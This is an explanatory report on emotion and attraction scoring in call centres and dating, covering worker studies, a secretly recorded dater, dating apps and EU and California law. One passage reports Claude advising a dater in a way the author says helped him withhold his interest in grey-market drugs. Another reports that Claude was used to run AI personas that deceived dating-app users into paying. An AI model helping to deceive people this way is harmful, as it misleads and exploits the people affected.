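A union can refuse on behalf of hundreds of agents without any of them having to confront a manager. In parts of Europe, works councils, which a company's employees elect to represent them, can also negotiate over monitoring. The labour researcher Virginia Doellgast explains in a Portside article that European workers have stronger rights than Americans to information and a say in decisions. Unionised American workers have some rights to information about AI, while those without a union have none and see only its effects. At some American call centres, the Communications Workers of America has won a requirement that managers tell workers whenever their calls are recorded.

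Employers may also learn of problems through union representation that they would not otherwise hear about. According to an interview published by the DeGroote School of Business, workers who fear punishment won't report problems with new technology, but a union can collect their complaints and pass them on. Managers who rely on engagement scores especially need this, because agents who fear the scores have good reason to pretend that all is well.

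Dencik and colleagues' interviews with BT workers show that having a union is not enough to prevent close monitoring. Many of the workers belonged to the Communications Workers Union, yet one described being "monitored to within an inch of our lives". Another described targets rising from 10 or 11 to as many as 16. The researchers found some of the workers through the union, so those interviewed may be more critical than their colleagues. Their complaints were also mainly about time targets. Still, a union that has not stopped an employer from counting the seconds between calls may struggle to stop it from scoring tone of voice.

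The terms of the agreement therefore matter a great deal. In *Türkiye*, a 2026 article on a survey of Turkish metalworkers, the global union federation IndustriALL argues that unions should take part from the design stage and that workers need a right to object. A union with those powers could reject the software, or accept it for training but forbid its use in discipline, while a union that only receives notice can do neither.

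An agreement has some value, but even a good one is not the same as individual consent, because the members who voted against it will have their voices scored too. Like a pay settlement, it can be fair to people who would have preferred a different one. Majority approval is a sound basis for rules about shifts and breaks, but a weaker one for inferring what a particular person feels, because privacy is supposed to protect people from majorities as well as from employers.

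### Acting for the machine

None of these studies measured the same workers before and after their employer began scoring them. The evidence about harm comes from scored workers' reports, their accounts of what happened to colleagues, and other people's fears.

Scored workers reported putting on a performance for the software. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term *emotional labour* for managing one's feelings and expressions because a job requires it. Flight attendants and nurses did this long before computers could score them, but they could relax when no passenger or patient was looking. The teacher whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed said software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons as part of her performance metrics. She learned to control her expressions and lower her voice so that the software would not detect stress.

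The teacher was also protecting her privacy, because she disagreed with an automated lesson plan and did not want her employer to find out from her face. Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotional labour lets workers keep their real feelings to themselves, and that software said to detect the feelings behind the performance threatens to take this away. The teacher said it became hard even to *have* negative feelings at work, because anyone who got "a little heated" would face an investigation.

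Scoring can burden some workers more than others. Two of the scored workers, both Black women, described having to stay positive with racist customers or patients while software monitored them. Boyd and Andalibi add that a monitored worker has to satisfy both the customer and the software, which may require different behaviour. If the software tends to misclassify a worker's resting face as angry, she must smile more than her colleagues to get the same score. One disabled respondent to the survey by Corvite and colleagues feared spending "a massive amount of energy" on masking, or imitating expected behaviour, even when alone in an office.

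All this acting also makes the scores less useful. If a model was trained on people who were not trying to score well, a high engagement score for an employee who is trying may show only that the employee has learned what raises it.

### Having to explain a low score

The most troubling story in the interviews is second-hand. The healthcare aide described a colleague who had not yet told their employer she was pregnant. The employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, and she felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain what the software had picked up. The employer later told her to improve or quit. She tried to improve, but eventually left.

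Neither the colleague nor the employer gave their own account, so we cannot tell how much the software contributed. But the story shows how scoring can expose a medical condition without detecting it. The best explanation for her low score was the condition she wanted to keep private. Someone with depression, chronic pain or a new prescription could face the same choice between disclosing it and looking like a bad employee.

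Some people would welcome this kind of help. One person with obsessive-compulsive disorder told Corvite and colleagues that software might detect a relapse early enough for the person affected to act on it. That benefit depends on the information reaching that person, but their manager has no obvious need for it.

### Discipline and dismissal

Scored workers also reported that managers used the results against people. The teacher said her employer warned teachers who did not express themselves "the right way" that it might not rehire them. The man from the camera-monitored call centre described a colleague's performance review that combined emotion tracking with other data and suggested the colleague was dissatisfied. He said managers then began to doubt whether the colleague could do the job. Neither worker described a dismissal that clearly resulted from a score.

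Scores might appeal to employers who want to dismiss someone. A manager in the same study said her organisation had once fired a woman without cause, and she thought emotion data could have helped to "build a case". She had no experience of the software and was describing what she would do with it, but her comment is more worrying than a vague fear of misuse because she would be in a position to misuse it.

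Employers can also penalise people less dramatically, through their pay. A worker at Teleperformance in Greece said that bonuses depended on performance statistics and two evaluations a week. If an employer includes a tone score in such a formula, an agent with a flat voice could lose money every month without a warning.

An accurate score can also cause problems for employees. Boyd and Andalibi describe a patent application for a system that would use estimated emotions to assess agents' skills and decide who gets which calls. Agents who were good at calming angry customers would get more of them. This makes sense for the customers, but the most patient agents would be shouted at more, and the best agents might burn out first. This is a risk of a proposed design, and workers have not reported it so far.

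### Complaints and organising

Staff at the camera-monitored call centre often complained to each other about the system, but only in person, so that the employer would have no digital record. This is evidence that people became more careful, but not that anyone abandoned a formal grievance or that a union drive failed.

The larger fear is that software could identify dissent nobody has voiced. An immigration officer who was not aware of being scored told Roemmich and colleagues that it was already unsafe for officers to say how they felt about certain changes. He worried that emotion recognition would reveal who disliked those changes. Employees can withhold criticism of a new policy more easily than they can hide a lack of enthusiasm while someone presents it.

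Workers in Greece described another obstacle to organising. They dealt with colleagues largely through apps such as Teams, competed with them in league tables, and struggled to learn what others disliked about the job. Dencik and colleagues attribute this to the wider system of digital management, so it would be wrong to blame emotion scoring, but scoring could make the problem worse by giving workers a reason to distrust the few channels they have for talking to each other.

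### From coaching to appraisal

*Function creep* is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. At work, the most likely form is using coaching data for appraisal. Burger King calls Patty a coaching tool, and the teacher's employer also used the word "coach" for conversations in which it told teachers how to feel about their lesson plans. Her scores already counted towards her performance metrics, so coaching and appraisal existed side by side.

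None of these studies follows a system from its introduction as a training aid to its later use in a disciplinary hearing, so they don't show that this shift happens. Fearing it is still reasonable, because it would take little effort. A supervisor who has agents' scores for coaching can rank the team by them without new software or recordings.

### Is the software to blame, or the management?

The call-centre workers whom Dencik and colleagues interviewed tended to blame the company's culture, its business model and their managers more than the technology. Many had found ways round the monitoring, such as turning their cameras away or putting something heavy on the keyboard to appear to be working. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) describes similar tactics among other monitored workers and concludes that they show ingenuity but offer limited protection. Such tactics would be of little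 use against voice scoring, since agents can't stop talking to customers.

Doellgast and O'Brady (2020), in *Making call center jobs better*, provide some support for blaming management. They surveyed American call-centre workers represented by the Communications Workers of America and concluded that employers could reduce stress and burnout by using monitoring to develop workers instead of disciplining them. But employers who use monitoring this way probably treat workers better in other ways too, so the survey may not isolate the effect of monitoring. It also predates the current software.

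If management is the problem, a ban on scoring could leave workers with the same managers timing their work. But the software may still be a concern. Corvite and colleagues draw on the theory that technology amplifies what an institution already intends to do. A considerate employer might use scores to notice that a team needs help, while a harsh one could use them to enforce cheerfulness on every call, which no supervisor has time to do in person.

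A considerate employer may not need the scores, however. NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* describes a study in which ordinary call logs predicted agents' stress better than data on their heart rate or movement. Long calls with unresolved problems were especially strong warning signs. The comparison did not include voice scoring, but it suggests that an employer could look at the work it assigns before trying to measure how people feel about it.

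### A trial that could separate them

Asking workers whether life has got worse since the software arrived would not show whether the software was responsible, because other things change at the same time. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a union survey in which 60.8% of call-centre workers said that AI had worsened their conditions. Their answers were about AI in general, and the average number of daily customer complaints had risen from 8.55 to 10.08 since its introduction. An employer that brings in scoring and a customer chatbot in the same year could easily blame one for the effects of the other.

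A better study would work with employers that already plan to introduce scoring and randomly choose which teams get it first. One group of teams would continue without scores. In a second group, only the agents would see their own scores, and in a third, supervisors would see the scores and use them in appraisals. All teams would keep their existing targets and call recording, and handle a similar mix of calls.

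The researchers would track burnout, sick leave and resignations for at least a year, measuring burnout with questionnaires that the employer never saw. They would also need to keep in touch with people who quit. Otherwise, if scoring drove out the most distressed agents, the scored teams could appear healthier than the rest.

The trial would have to be much larger than the bank's experiment with shared breaks, which changed the schedules of only two teams. Teammates share a manager and often a mood, so 15 of them provide less information than 15 unconnected agents. On reasonable assumptions, detecting a modest rise in burnout (a fifth of a standard deviation) would take about 45 teams of 15 in each group, or roughly 2,000 agents in all. A large company could run a trial of this size. Teleperformance employed more than 12,000 people in Greece alone when Dencik and colleagues did their research.

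If burnout rose only where supervisors saw the scores, the main problem would be how managers used them, and strictly limiting access might be enough. If burnout also rose among agents whose scores nobody else could see, being scored would itself be harmful, and limiting access would not prevent that harm.

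## Who has to agree when a date is recorded and scored?

Someone on a first date is freer to refuse a recording than an employee is, because they can go home without losing any pay. But they can't refuse if nobody asks them, as happened in the best-known case of 2026.

### 150 dates in New York

On 29 November 2026 the *New York Times* profiled a hedge fund manager in his late twenties, whom it named only by his middle name, Kyle. *Gick på 150 dejter* (Sällström, 2026), which summarises the article, reports that he went on 150 dates with about 80 women in a year. He had used AI to improve his photographs on the dating app Hinge and got plenty of matches, but many of the women lost touch after a date or two, which was the problem he wanted to solve.

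凤凰网's *男子相亲时偷偷录音，让AI复盘约会，结果被交友平台封禁* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the *Times* and TechCrunch, describes how he tried to find out why. On some of the dates he most looked forward to, he ran Granola, an app that transcribes conversations, without telling the woman. Afterwards he uploaded the transcript to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked for a "post-date intelligence" report.

Claude's advice could be specific. On one date, Kyle had talked at length about peptides, some of which people buy from unlicensed sellers. Claude told him never to discuss grey-market products with a woman whose job was to ensure compliance with the rules of the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

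Some of the women Kyle dated first learned of the recordings from a journalist, according to *A man secretly recorded his dates* (El Khyat, 2026). One of the two who spoke to the *Times* was shocked and said it was wrong to record people without their permission. The other found the recording odd but was more bothered by his dependence on AI, and said she couldn't date someone who trusted it that much. Sällström reports that this woman had stopped seeing him because of it. Kyle's use of AI to find out why his dates weren't working out was therefore part of the problem in at least one case, though one woman out of 80 can't explain the rest.

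Kyle told the *Times* that he regretted the recordings. Hinge, Tinder and The League, all owned by Match Group, had already banned him in October. Hinge has not given a reason, and TechCrunch thought using AI was unlikely to be enough to explain the ban. New York lets one participant record a conversation without telling the others, so the recordings themselves were apparently legal.

None of these accounts mentions a numerical score for how attracted a woman was to Kyle. He asked for feedback on his own performance, which is about as innocent a request as a dater could make, but it still required the words of women who had not agreed to anything.

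### Which wrongs remain if he asks only about himself

Kyle secretly recorded the women, passed their words to companies, had software assess their dates with him, and meant to use the results to be more successful with women. People who dislike one of these acts may not mind another, so it helps to consider them separately.

The secret recording is the clearest wrong. A woman might have kept quiet about her salary or her divorce if she had known about the transcript, and she lost that choice even if Kyle never read any of it.

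Uploading the transcript was a further disclosure. Someone who tells a date about her ex-husband's drinking hasn't agreed to share it with two technology companies. The AI Incident Database lists a lawsuit from July 2026, Chamberlain v. Granola, which alleges that Granola recorded people without their consent to train AI. Whatever the court decides, Kyle's dates had less control than he did, because he could delete a transcript from his account, while they had no account and didn't know the transcript existed.

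Like Kyle, Emmie Chang, founder of an AI sales company, asks about herself. On most first dates, her phone sits recording on a chair or the tabletop, and she later asks Claude whether she could be "more engaging or empathetic", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Tangermann (2026) in *People Are Starting to Record Every Conversation They Have*. She doesn't ask Claude to score her date, but judging whether she was engaging requires considering how he responded.

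Kyle may not have needed the recording. If he had just told Claude that he spent much of the evening talking about peptides to a woman in FDA compliance, it would presumably have given the same advice. A transcript is more useful for faults the user didn't notice, such as interrupting. Even then, a recording of the user's own voice might be enough.

It is harder to say whether it was wrong to act on the advice. If Kyle had bored someone, it was good manners to talk about something else next time. But a woman who works in drug regulation might want to know that her date is interested in unapproved drugs, and Claude had in effect advised him to keep that from women like her. A friend could have given him the same advice, so this worry isn't specific to software.

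### Which wrongs remain if both people agree

If both people agree, the recording is no longer secret. The rest depends on what they agreed to.

MatchTalk AI is an iPhone app for recording romantic conversations. Its developer's store listing, Amaharashi's *Date Talk Analyzer*, tells users to get their date's explicit consent before recording and analysing the date's voice. That is better than nothing, but it leaves the user to explain what happens to the recording, and a date who agrees only to be recorded has agreed to very little of it. Under MatchTalk AI's *Privacy Policy*, the app sends the audio to outside AI services such as Google's Gemini. The user gets back speaking time and speed, along with an "emotional expression score" and a "compatibility score", which the policy describes as interpretations or entertainment. The policy says recordings stay on the user's phone in principle,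 but the store listing mentions temporary storage on the company's servers. The operator may also use voice data that doesn't identify anyone to develop new measures.

Other vendors leave the other person on the date out of the consent process. Rizz Agent AI, which promotes AI dating tools, admits in its *AI Dating Tools Privacy Comparison* that the person on the other side of a voice-based tool has not consented to AI processing.

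When people are asked also matters. Michelle Lim, who runs an AI marketing company, assumes that people are recording her and complained to the *Journal* that being asked "almost kills the mood". That is a poor reason not to ask, but asking at the restaurant table puts people under pressure. Saying no can look like having something to hide, and a woman alone with a man she has just met may not want to annoy him. A message the day before would be fairer, since she could refuse or cancel from home. She should also be able to change her mind at the end of the evening, when she knows what she has said.

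Even careful consent from both people on a date does not cover everyone they mention or every use of their scores. If a woman describes her sister's illness, the sister has not agreed to have it recorded. The woman may also be happy for her and her date to see how the evening went without agreeing to let him use her score to work out which compliments wear down her resistance.

Refusing also becomes harder as a relationship becomes more serious. It is easy to leave a first date, but someone who shares a home or children with the person asking may be about as free to refuse as the call-centre workers who had to sign or leave.

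### What dating services do with voices and feedback

Dating companies could bring this kind of scoring to millions of people, but the services that journalists described in 2026 mostly predict whom a user will like before the two have met.

Known is a dating app that launched in San Francisco in February. A new user talks to an AI matchmaker for about 30 minutes, and the software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as the answers, according to Song (2026), in *AI Dating App*. The user then waits for a match and pays $15 to meet. One user, Marie Lansley, had an interview of about 15 minutes, according to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). Weeks later she was matched with a man who was not her type, and she got a written summary of why the two might be compatible.

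Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) describes two smaller services. Amata arranges about 2,000 first dates a month between people who have both accepted an AI matchmaker's suggestion. Joey interviews people by phone, asking questions such as how often they have talked to their family that week, and later advises them as they date. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) describes features of two large apps. Tinder's Chemistry suggests profiles that suit a user's interests, and Hinge offers conversation starters and feedback on profiles. Tinder also scored speech in a temporary 2025 game, in which users flirted aloud with a bot and got a rating of up to three flames (Fortune, 2025).

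| Service | What the software uses | What the user gets | Does it infer attraction between two people from their conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Voice interview, later feedback on dates | A match and a reason for it | No |
| Amata | Talks with an AI matchmaker | A planned first date | No |
| Joey | Phone interview, the user's own questions | Introductions and advice | No, though its advice may include guesses |
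| Tinder's Chemistry | The user's interests | Suggested profiles | No |
| Tinder's 2025 game | The user's flirting with a bot | A rating of the user | No, because there is no second person |
| MatchTalk AI | A recorded conversation | Scores for compatibility and expression | Yes, or something close to it |

None of these accounts describes software that scores a video date. MatchTalk, the one service in the table that comes close to scoring attraction, has too few ratings for Apple to display an average, which suggests that few people use it.

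However, SFist (2026) reports that Known follows up with users after each date and uses their answers to improve later matches. People's own reports are the best labels for attraction, and Known already has voice interviews from both people. With enough dates, it could train a model to look for attraction in speech, though nothing in these accounts suggests that it has done so. But a user who reports that her date was nervous and dull already adds to the company's record of him, and he may never see what she wrote.

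Text chats raise the same difficulty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that Grindr said it would ask users for permission to train AI on their chat history. But two people write each chat, so one user's permission can't cover the other's messages. *Dating Apps Need to Learn How Consent Works* (Collings, 2025) describes a complaint by the privacy group noyb alleging that Bumble failed to give users required information about a feature that used OpenAI to write opening messages from their data.

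More voice-based services are coming. According to Global Dating Insights' *Hinge Founder Raises $18M for Voice-Based App Overtone*, Match Group is among the investors in Overtone, which plans to use voice and AI for introductions. A company that hosts spoken conversations could score them much more easily than one that hosts photographs.

### Recorders in private life

Anyone with a phone can record a date without a dating service. Tangermann describes people in technology circles who record all their conversations, at work and outside it, many of them without asking. Brown, in *Why Apple Should Buy Granola*, thinks there is a very good chance that someone has secretly recorded the reader. Both write about a world where AI tools are unusually common, and the habits of a few enthusiastic founders don't show how many schoolteachers or nurses record their dates.

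In both of the reported dating cases the recorder was an app, and Chang's phone was in plain view. Phones are so common on restaurant tables that the other person can't tell from seeing one that it is recording. Wearable devices could make recording harder to notice. Tangermann mentions a backlash against Meta's AI glasses, some of whose wearers have harassed strangers.

Researchers have also tried sensors that measure the body. University of Cincinnati's *AJC* (2024) describes wearable equipment that could tell four kinds of conversation apart with up to 75% accuracy. Iman Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the university, said a modified version could measure how interested a date was. That would be a different and probably harder task, and it would be difficult to do in secret because the date would have to wear the sensors.

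### Misuse that has happened and misuse that could

The most serious risk is that someone treats a high attraction score as consent to sex. None of the reports discussed here describes a case, but the risk is foreseeable. A score describes how someone seemed to feel during a conversation, while consent is agreement to a particular act and can be withdrawn at any moment. Someone can be strongly attracted to a date and still want to go home alone, so even a perfectly accurate score would not be evidence of consent. Most high scores could also be wrong if the scoring were only as accurate as in the older voice studies. An attacker might also cite the score afterwards to explain why he had believed the other person was willing.

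Companies have already used software to keep users who were starting to have doubts, though in text chats and not on dates. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report on a studio that used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the operators claimed every user was real, although three in four profiles were AI. The software moved each relationship through preset stages and flagged users who began to suspect a bot. If someone asked for a video call, a paid human took over to reassure them. An operator could track interest in much the same way and send a compliment whenever it faded.

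Face-to-face use of such methods is foreseeable, and at least one product, Q, is advertised for something similar. Q listens to a conversation as it happens and gives the user cues through an earpiece, including "when to close" and "when to shut up". It is advertised with the promise that "she won't hear a thing". Q scores only the user, on qualities such as confidence and "closing ability", and saves the full audio. The advertising isn't evidence that anyone uses Q or that it works, but it shows that a product that scores only its user can still be intended for use on someone else.

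*The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026) reports that people are reading their partners' chatbot histories and finding painful secrets. Scoring a partner's recorded conversations is a foreseeable next step, and couples who live together have many conversations to record. A jealous husband could demand to know why his wife sounded warmer on the phone to a colleague than she did at dinner. She would then face the same pressure to explain herself as the healthcare aide's colleague, who felt she had to reveal her pregnancy to account for a low score. Reading chat histories also affects people like Kyle's dates, because a later girlfriend who opened his account could find what they had told him.

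Scoring could also foreseeably expose someone's sexual orientation. Suppose a man records an evening with a male friend, and software scores the friend as attracted to him. If the friend is gay and has told nobody, he could lose his family or, in some countries, his freedom. A mistaken score could do the same harm to a straight man if people believed it. There is little reason to trust software to score attraction between men, since everyone in the MatchNMingle speed-dating data was heterosexual.

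People already rank their dates without automatic scoring. Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?* (2026) describes a spreadsheet that Rana el Kaliouby, an AI scientist, kept of her dates, with entries such as "Shirt not ironed; no chemistry". Tinder's game let people share their own flirting scores with friends, which is fairly harmless because they had chosen to play. A service that combined many people's recordings or feedback into one desirability score per user is foreseeable and would be more serious. Someone whom several dates found dull might get fewer introductions and never learn why.

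Intimate records can be sold along with the company that holds them. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The sale would include users' data, except that of users under 18. Dating companies are sold too. Bumble's buyer valued it at $1.3 billion in November, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026). Such a sale isn't a misuse in itself, but the company a dater trusted may not be the one that ends up with the records.

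A breach of recorded dates is foreseeable, and the people recorded would find it hard to judge the danger beforehand. Digital Rights Watch (2026) points out in *Too Much Information* that Hinge has told users both that it keeps their face data for the lifetime of the account and that it deletes face templates within 24 hours. Smalley (2026) reports in *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations* that Ireland's data-protection regulator decided in November to fine Match Group €11 million because Tinder's download tool left out some of the data Tinder held on users. Those users at least had accounts with the company, whereas a woman whose date uploaded her voice to a start-up would not know which company to ask for her data.

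### Isn't this just like telling a friend?

Defenders of date scoring point out that people have always discussed their dates with friends. El Khyat, by contrast, treats calling a friend as the normal thing that Kyle failed to do.

We can test the comparison by changing one part of the story at a time. If Kyle described the evening to his flatmate from memory, almost nobody would object. If he described it from memory to Claude, some people would find that sad, and the woman who disliked his trust in AI might still stop seeing him, but it is hard to say that he would have wronged her. If he secretly recorded the date and played the recording to his flatmate, most women would surely be angry, although no AI is involved. This suggests that the secret recording causes most of the harm and is the first point at which the comparison with a friend fails.

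The comparison holds better for text messages. ABC News reports that interpreting messages is one of the most common ways daters use chatbots. Someone who sends a text knows that the recipient has a copy and may show it to a friend. Pasting the text into a chatbot still gives it to a company, but the sender had less reason than someone talking over dinner to expect that their words would be forgotten.

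A chatbot may be a better confidant than a flatmate in one respect, because a flatmate might know the woman's colleagues and repeat the story at a party. If Kyle had typed in only his own recollections and left out her name, she might reasonably have preferred that he tell Claude instead.

Friends have other advantages, though. A friend who had heard about 80 women might have asked Kyle whether he should stop analysing them, or refused to help. Friends also forget, while an account with years of transcripts lets a user compare every woman he has dated. Anyone who gets into the account can do the same.

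### What a study of scored daters would need

There is little evidence about how scoring affects daters. The speed-dating studies tested whether software could work out who liked whom, and the participants knew that researchers were recording them. The studies didn't test what happens when a dater sees the other person's score. Two women who spoke to a newspaper objected for different reasons, but two interviews are too few to show how common either reason is.

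A survey could test whether people object more when a man consults a chatbot about a date than when he consults a friend. Researchers would describe the same date to several hundred single people, randomly varying whether the man recorded it and whether he consulted a friend or a chatbot, and ask how wronged they would feel in the woman's place. If people objected about equally to the secret recording in the friend and chatbot versions, the use of AI would matter less than headlines about Kyle suggest.

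Consent would have to be measured on real dates. Researchers could arrange first dates and randomly assign how one person in each couple is asked to allow a recording. In half the couples, the other dater would ask at the table, and in the rest, a researcher would ask in private and keep the answer secret. The difference between the two agreement rates would show how many people say yes out of politeness. If 80% agreed at the table and 60% in private, about 80 couples in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

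Couples in which both people had agreed in private could then join a second experiment. Some couples would have an unrecorded date, some would each receive feedback on their own behaviour, and some would also see an estimate of the other person's interest. Afterwards the researchers would ask each dater separately how freely they had talked, whether they had felt pressure, and whether they wanted to meet again. Some weeks later, the researchers could check whether people who were shown a high estimate had kept pursuing someone who said no.

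No such experiment could safely study stalking or abuse, and these harms are probably too rare to show up in a few hundred first dates. Organisations that support victims of domestic abuse would be better placed to find them. They could start by asking clients whether a partner has recorded their conversations and analysed them with software.

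## Which recordings and scores do the laws cover?

No legislature has passed a law specifically about interaction scores. The European Union regulates software that infers emotions, California has banned employers from using it on staff starting in 2027, and older American laws cover the recording itself or measurements of a voice. An employer may therefore be legally allowed to record a call and score the customer's mood but not the agent's.

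### What the EU bans at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties chapter six months later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €140 million.

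The Act defines an emotion recognition system as software "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from a person's biometric data. Biometric data here means data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or gait, even if it doesn't reveal who they are. The article containing the ban does not itself limit how the software detects emotions, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied the definition's biometric condition to the ban in guidelines issued in February 2025.

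Because of this condition, the ban does not cover most text. Under the guidelines, an employer may infer a mood from the words of a message without breaking the ban, but not from the rhythm of the typing, which is a behavioural characteristic. It is less clear whether the ban covers transcripts of spoken calls. Software processes a voice to produce the transcript, but the chatbot scores only the words. The most natural reading is that the ban therefore does not cover the score. If so, an employer could keep scoring its agents' feelings by switching from audio to transcripts. It might lose little accuracy, since chatbots did well from transcripts alone in the Japanese drugstore study.

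Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice software to track its agents' emotions, but it may use the same software on callers, for instance to help agents cope with angry ones. Both voices are usually on the same recording. If the software mixed them up, as sometimes happened at the French travel agency, the company would be scoring its own staff without knowing it.

Other examples in the guidelines are stricter. Employers may not use emotion recognition on job applicants or new staff on trial periods. They also may not monitor a team's emotional tone from its video calls, even to prevent conflict. However, they may use the software for an employee's own training if the results never reach the people who make personnel decisions and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. This separates coaching from appraisal, as many workers would want, but an agent can't easily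 check that her supervisor hasn't seen the results.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" covers people's lives and health but not the protection of property from theft or fraud. "Medical" does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout, so an employer can't justify scoring everyone's voice as a wellbeing measure. Detecting tiredness or pain doesn't need an exception, because the Act's preamble classes them as physical states, so a haulage company can use software that detects when a driver is falling asleep.

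The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the ban. The Dutch data-protection authority also had doubts about what the ban means, and in late 2024 it held a consultation on questions including what counts as an emotion, what counts as biometric data and where the workplace ends. In its response, EPIC called for a ban without exceptions.

### What other users in the EU must do

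The Act lets companies use emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools, but sets conditions. In its transparency guidelines, the European Commission (2026) classes every emotion recognition system that the Act does not ban as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must test and document the systems' accuracy, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines also class smartwatches as high-risk if they detect feelings from heart rate.

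The high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies could follow were late. By October 2026, European Parliament Research counted only one, on quality management. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, a much greater burden for a two-person dating start-up than for a bank.

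Since 2 August 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. It can do so in writing, aloud or with a standard icon. The usual announcement that a call "may be recorded" would not be enough, because people must be told about the emotion recognition itself.

The European Commission applies this duty to both live analysis and later analysis of recordings. That is sensible, because a caller's privacy doesn't depend on when the software runs. But a company that decides to score last year's calls will find the duty hard to meet, since it can no longer warn those callers before they speak. A company that might want such scores should tell callers from the start, or else not score its old recordings.

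Notice gives people limited protection. The AI Act does not require the company to explain why it is scoring them, though data-protection law usually does. Giving notice also does not make an unlawful use lawful, so the workplace ban still applies to an employer that tells its staff about the scoring.

The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI that employers use to evaluate workers or decide on promotion, dismissal and task allocation. This category applies whether or not the AI uses biometric data, so it includes software that rates agents by the sentiment of their typed messages, which the ban does not cover. From December 2027, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such software, but the Act does not require the workers' agreement.

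Dating services face a further ban, which applies everywhere, on using biometric data to sort individuals into categories in order to infer their sex life or sexual orientation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), categorising typically means establishing whether someone belongs to a group with a predefined characteristic. A score for how much Anna liked Ben on one video date doesn't obviously do that. But a service would be doing much what the ban describes if it compared a man's scores over 20 dates and concluded that he responded more warmly to men than to the women he had signed up to meet.

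The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private person who runs a transcript of a date through a chatbot has no duties under it, but a company that sells an app for scoring dates does.

### Data protection law and the Hungarian bank

Companies in the EU must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. They need a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data, and they must explain that use clearly to the people concerned, who can often object. These rules cover typed text as well as voices.

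The Budapest Bank case shows how much the laws can do without a ban on emotion recognition. The bank used AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls. The software looked for keywords and signs of emotion and ranked calls by how dissatisfied the caller seemed, which helped staff decide whom to call back. The Commission later gave a similar use as an example of what call centres may do. The bank told callers that it was recording them, but not that software would assess their feelings.

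The bank argued that it had a *legitimate interest*, a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent if its interest outweighs the rights of the people affected. Hungary's data-protection authority rejected this argument in February 2022. The bank had rated the processing as high-risk in its own assessment but had done little to reduce the risk, and callers could not effectively object because they didn't know about the analysis. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions or bring the practice into line with the law.

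The order shows that scoring callers can break the GDPR even when the AI Act allows it. It is less clear how widely the decision applies, because Hungary's regulator cannot bind those in other countries and the bank made its position worse by not telling callers about the analysis. A company would have a much better defence if it asked callers to press 1 to agree to emotion analysis and served those who didn't equally well.

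The GDPR gives extra protection to data about attraction. Companies generally need explicit consent to use data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveals orientation indirectly. A high score for a man's attraction to another man clearly reveals his orientation. Data about anger or boredom doesn't get this protection just for being about those emotions, and voice data gets it as biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone.

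Like the AI Act, the GDPR does not cover purely personal activity. National criminal law may still apply to someone who secretly records a date. Germany, for instance, makes it a crime to record another person's private speech without authorisation.

### California's law for employers

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 as Chapter 853 of that year's laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool with AI "on employees" for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also bars them from using such a tool to collect neural data, meaning information from measuring the activity of an employee's brain or other parts of the nervous system. Information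 inferred from non-neural sources doesn't count, so a guess about someone's thoughts from a voice recording would not be neural data.

The law defines a workplace surveillance tool as almost anything, other than a person watching directly, that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour. The data need not be biometric, so the law covers typed messages and call transcripts, which the EU ban leaves out. It applies to private and public employers, including cities and the state's universities. It does not cover pupils, and it probably doesn't cover job applicants, since it protects people the employer already employs.

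The ban has an exception for work on aircraft, defence, space and national security where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. The safety clause is less clear. It lets an employer use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as allowing it to infer emotions for safety, while a union could argue that safety tools are legal only if they infer no emotions. Legislators deleted wording from an earlier version that explicitly stated the union's reading, which helps the employer. Commentators already differ, with the trade publication HR Dive reporting that the law permits such tools for safety and Barnes & Thornburg describing safety tools as permitted if they stay outside the ban.

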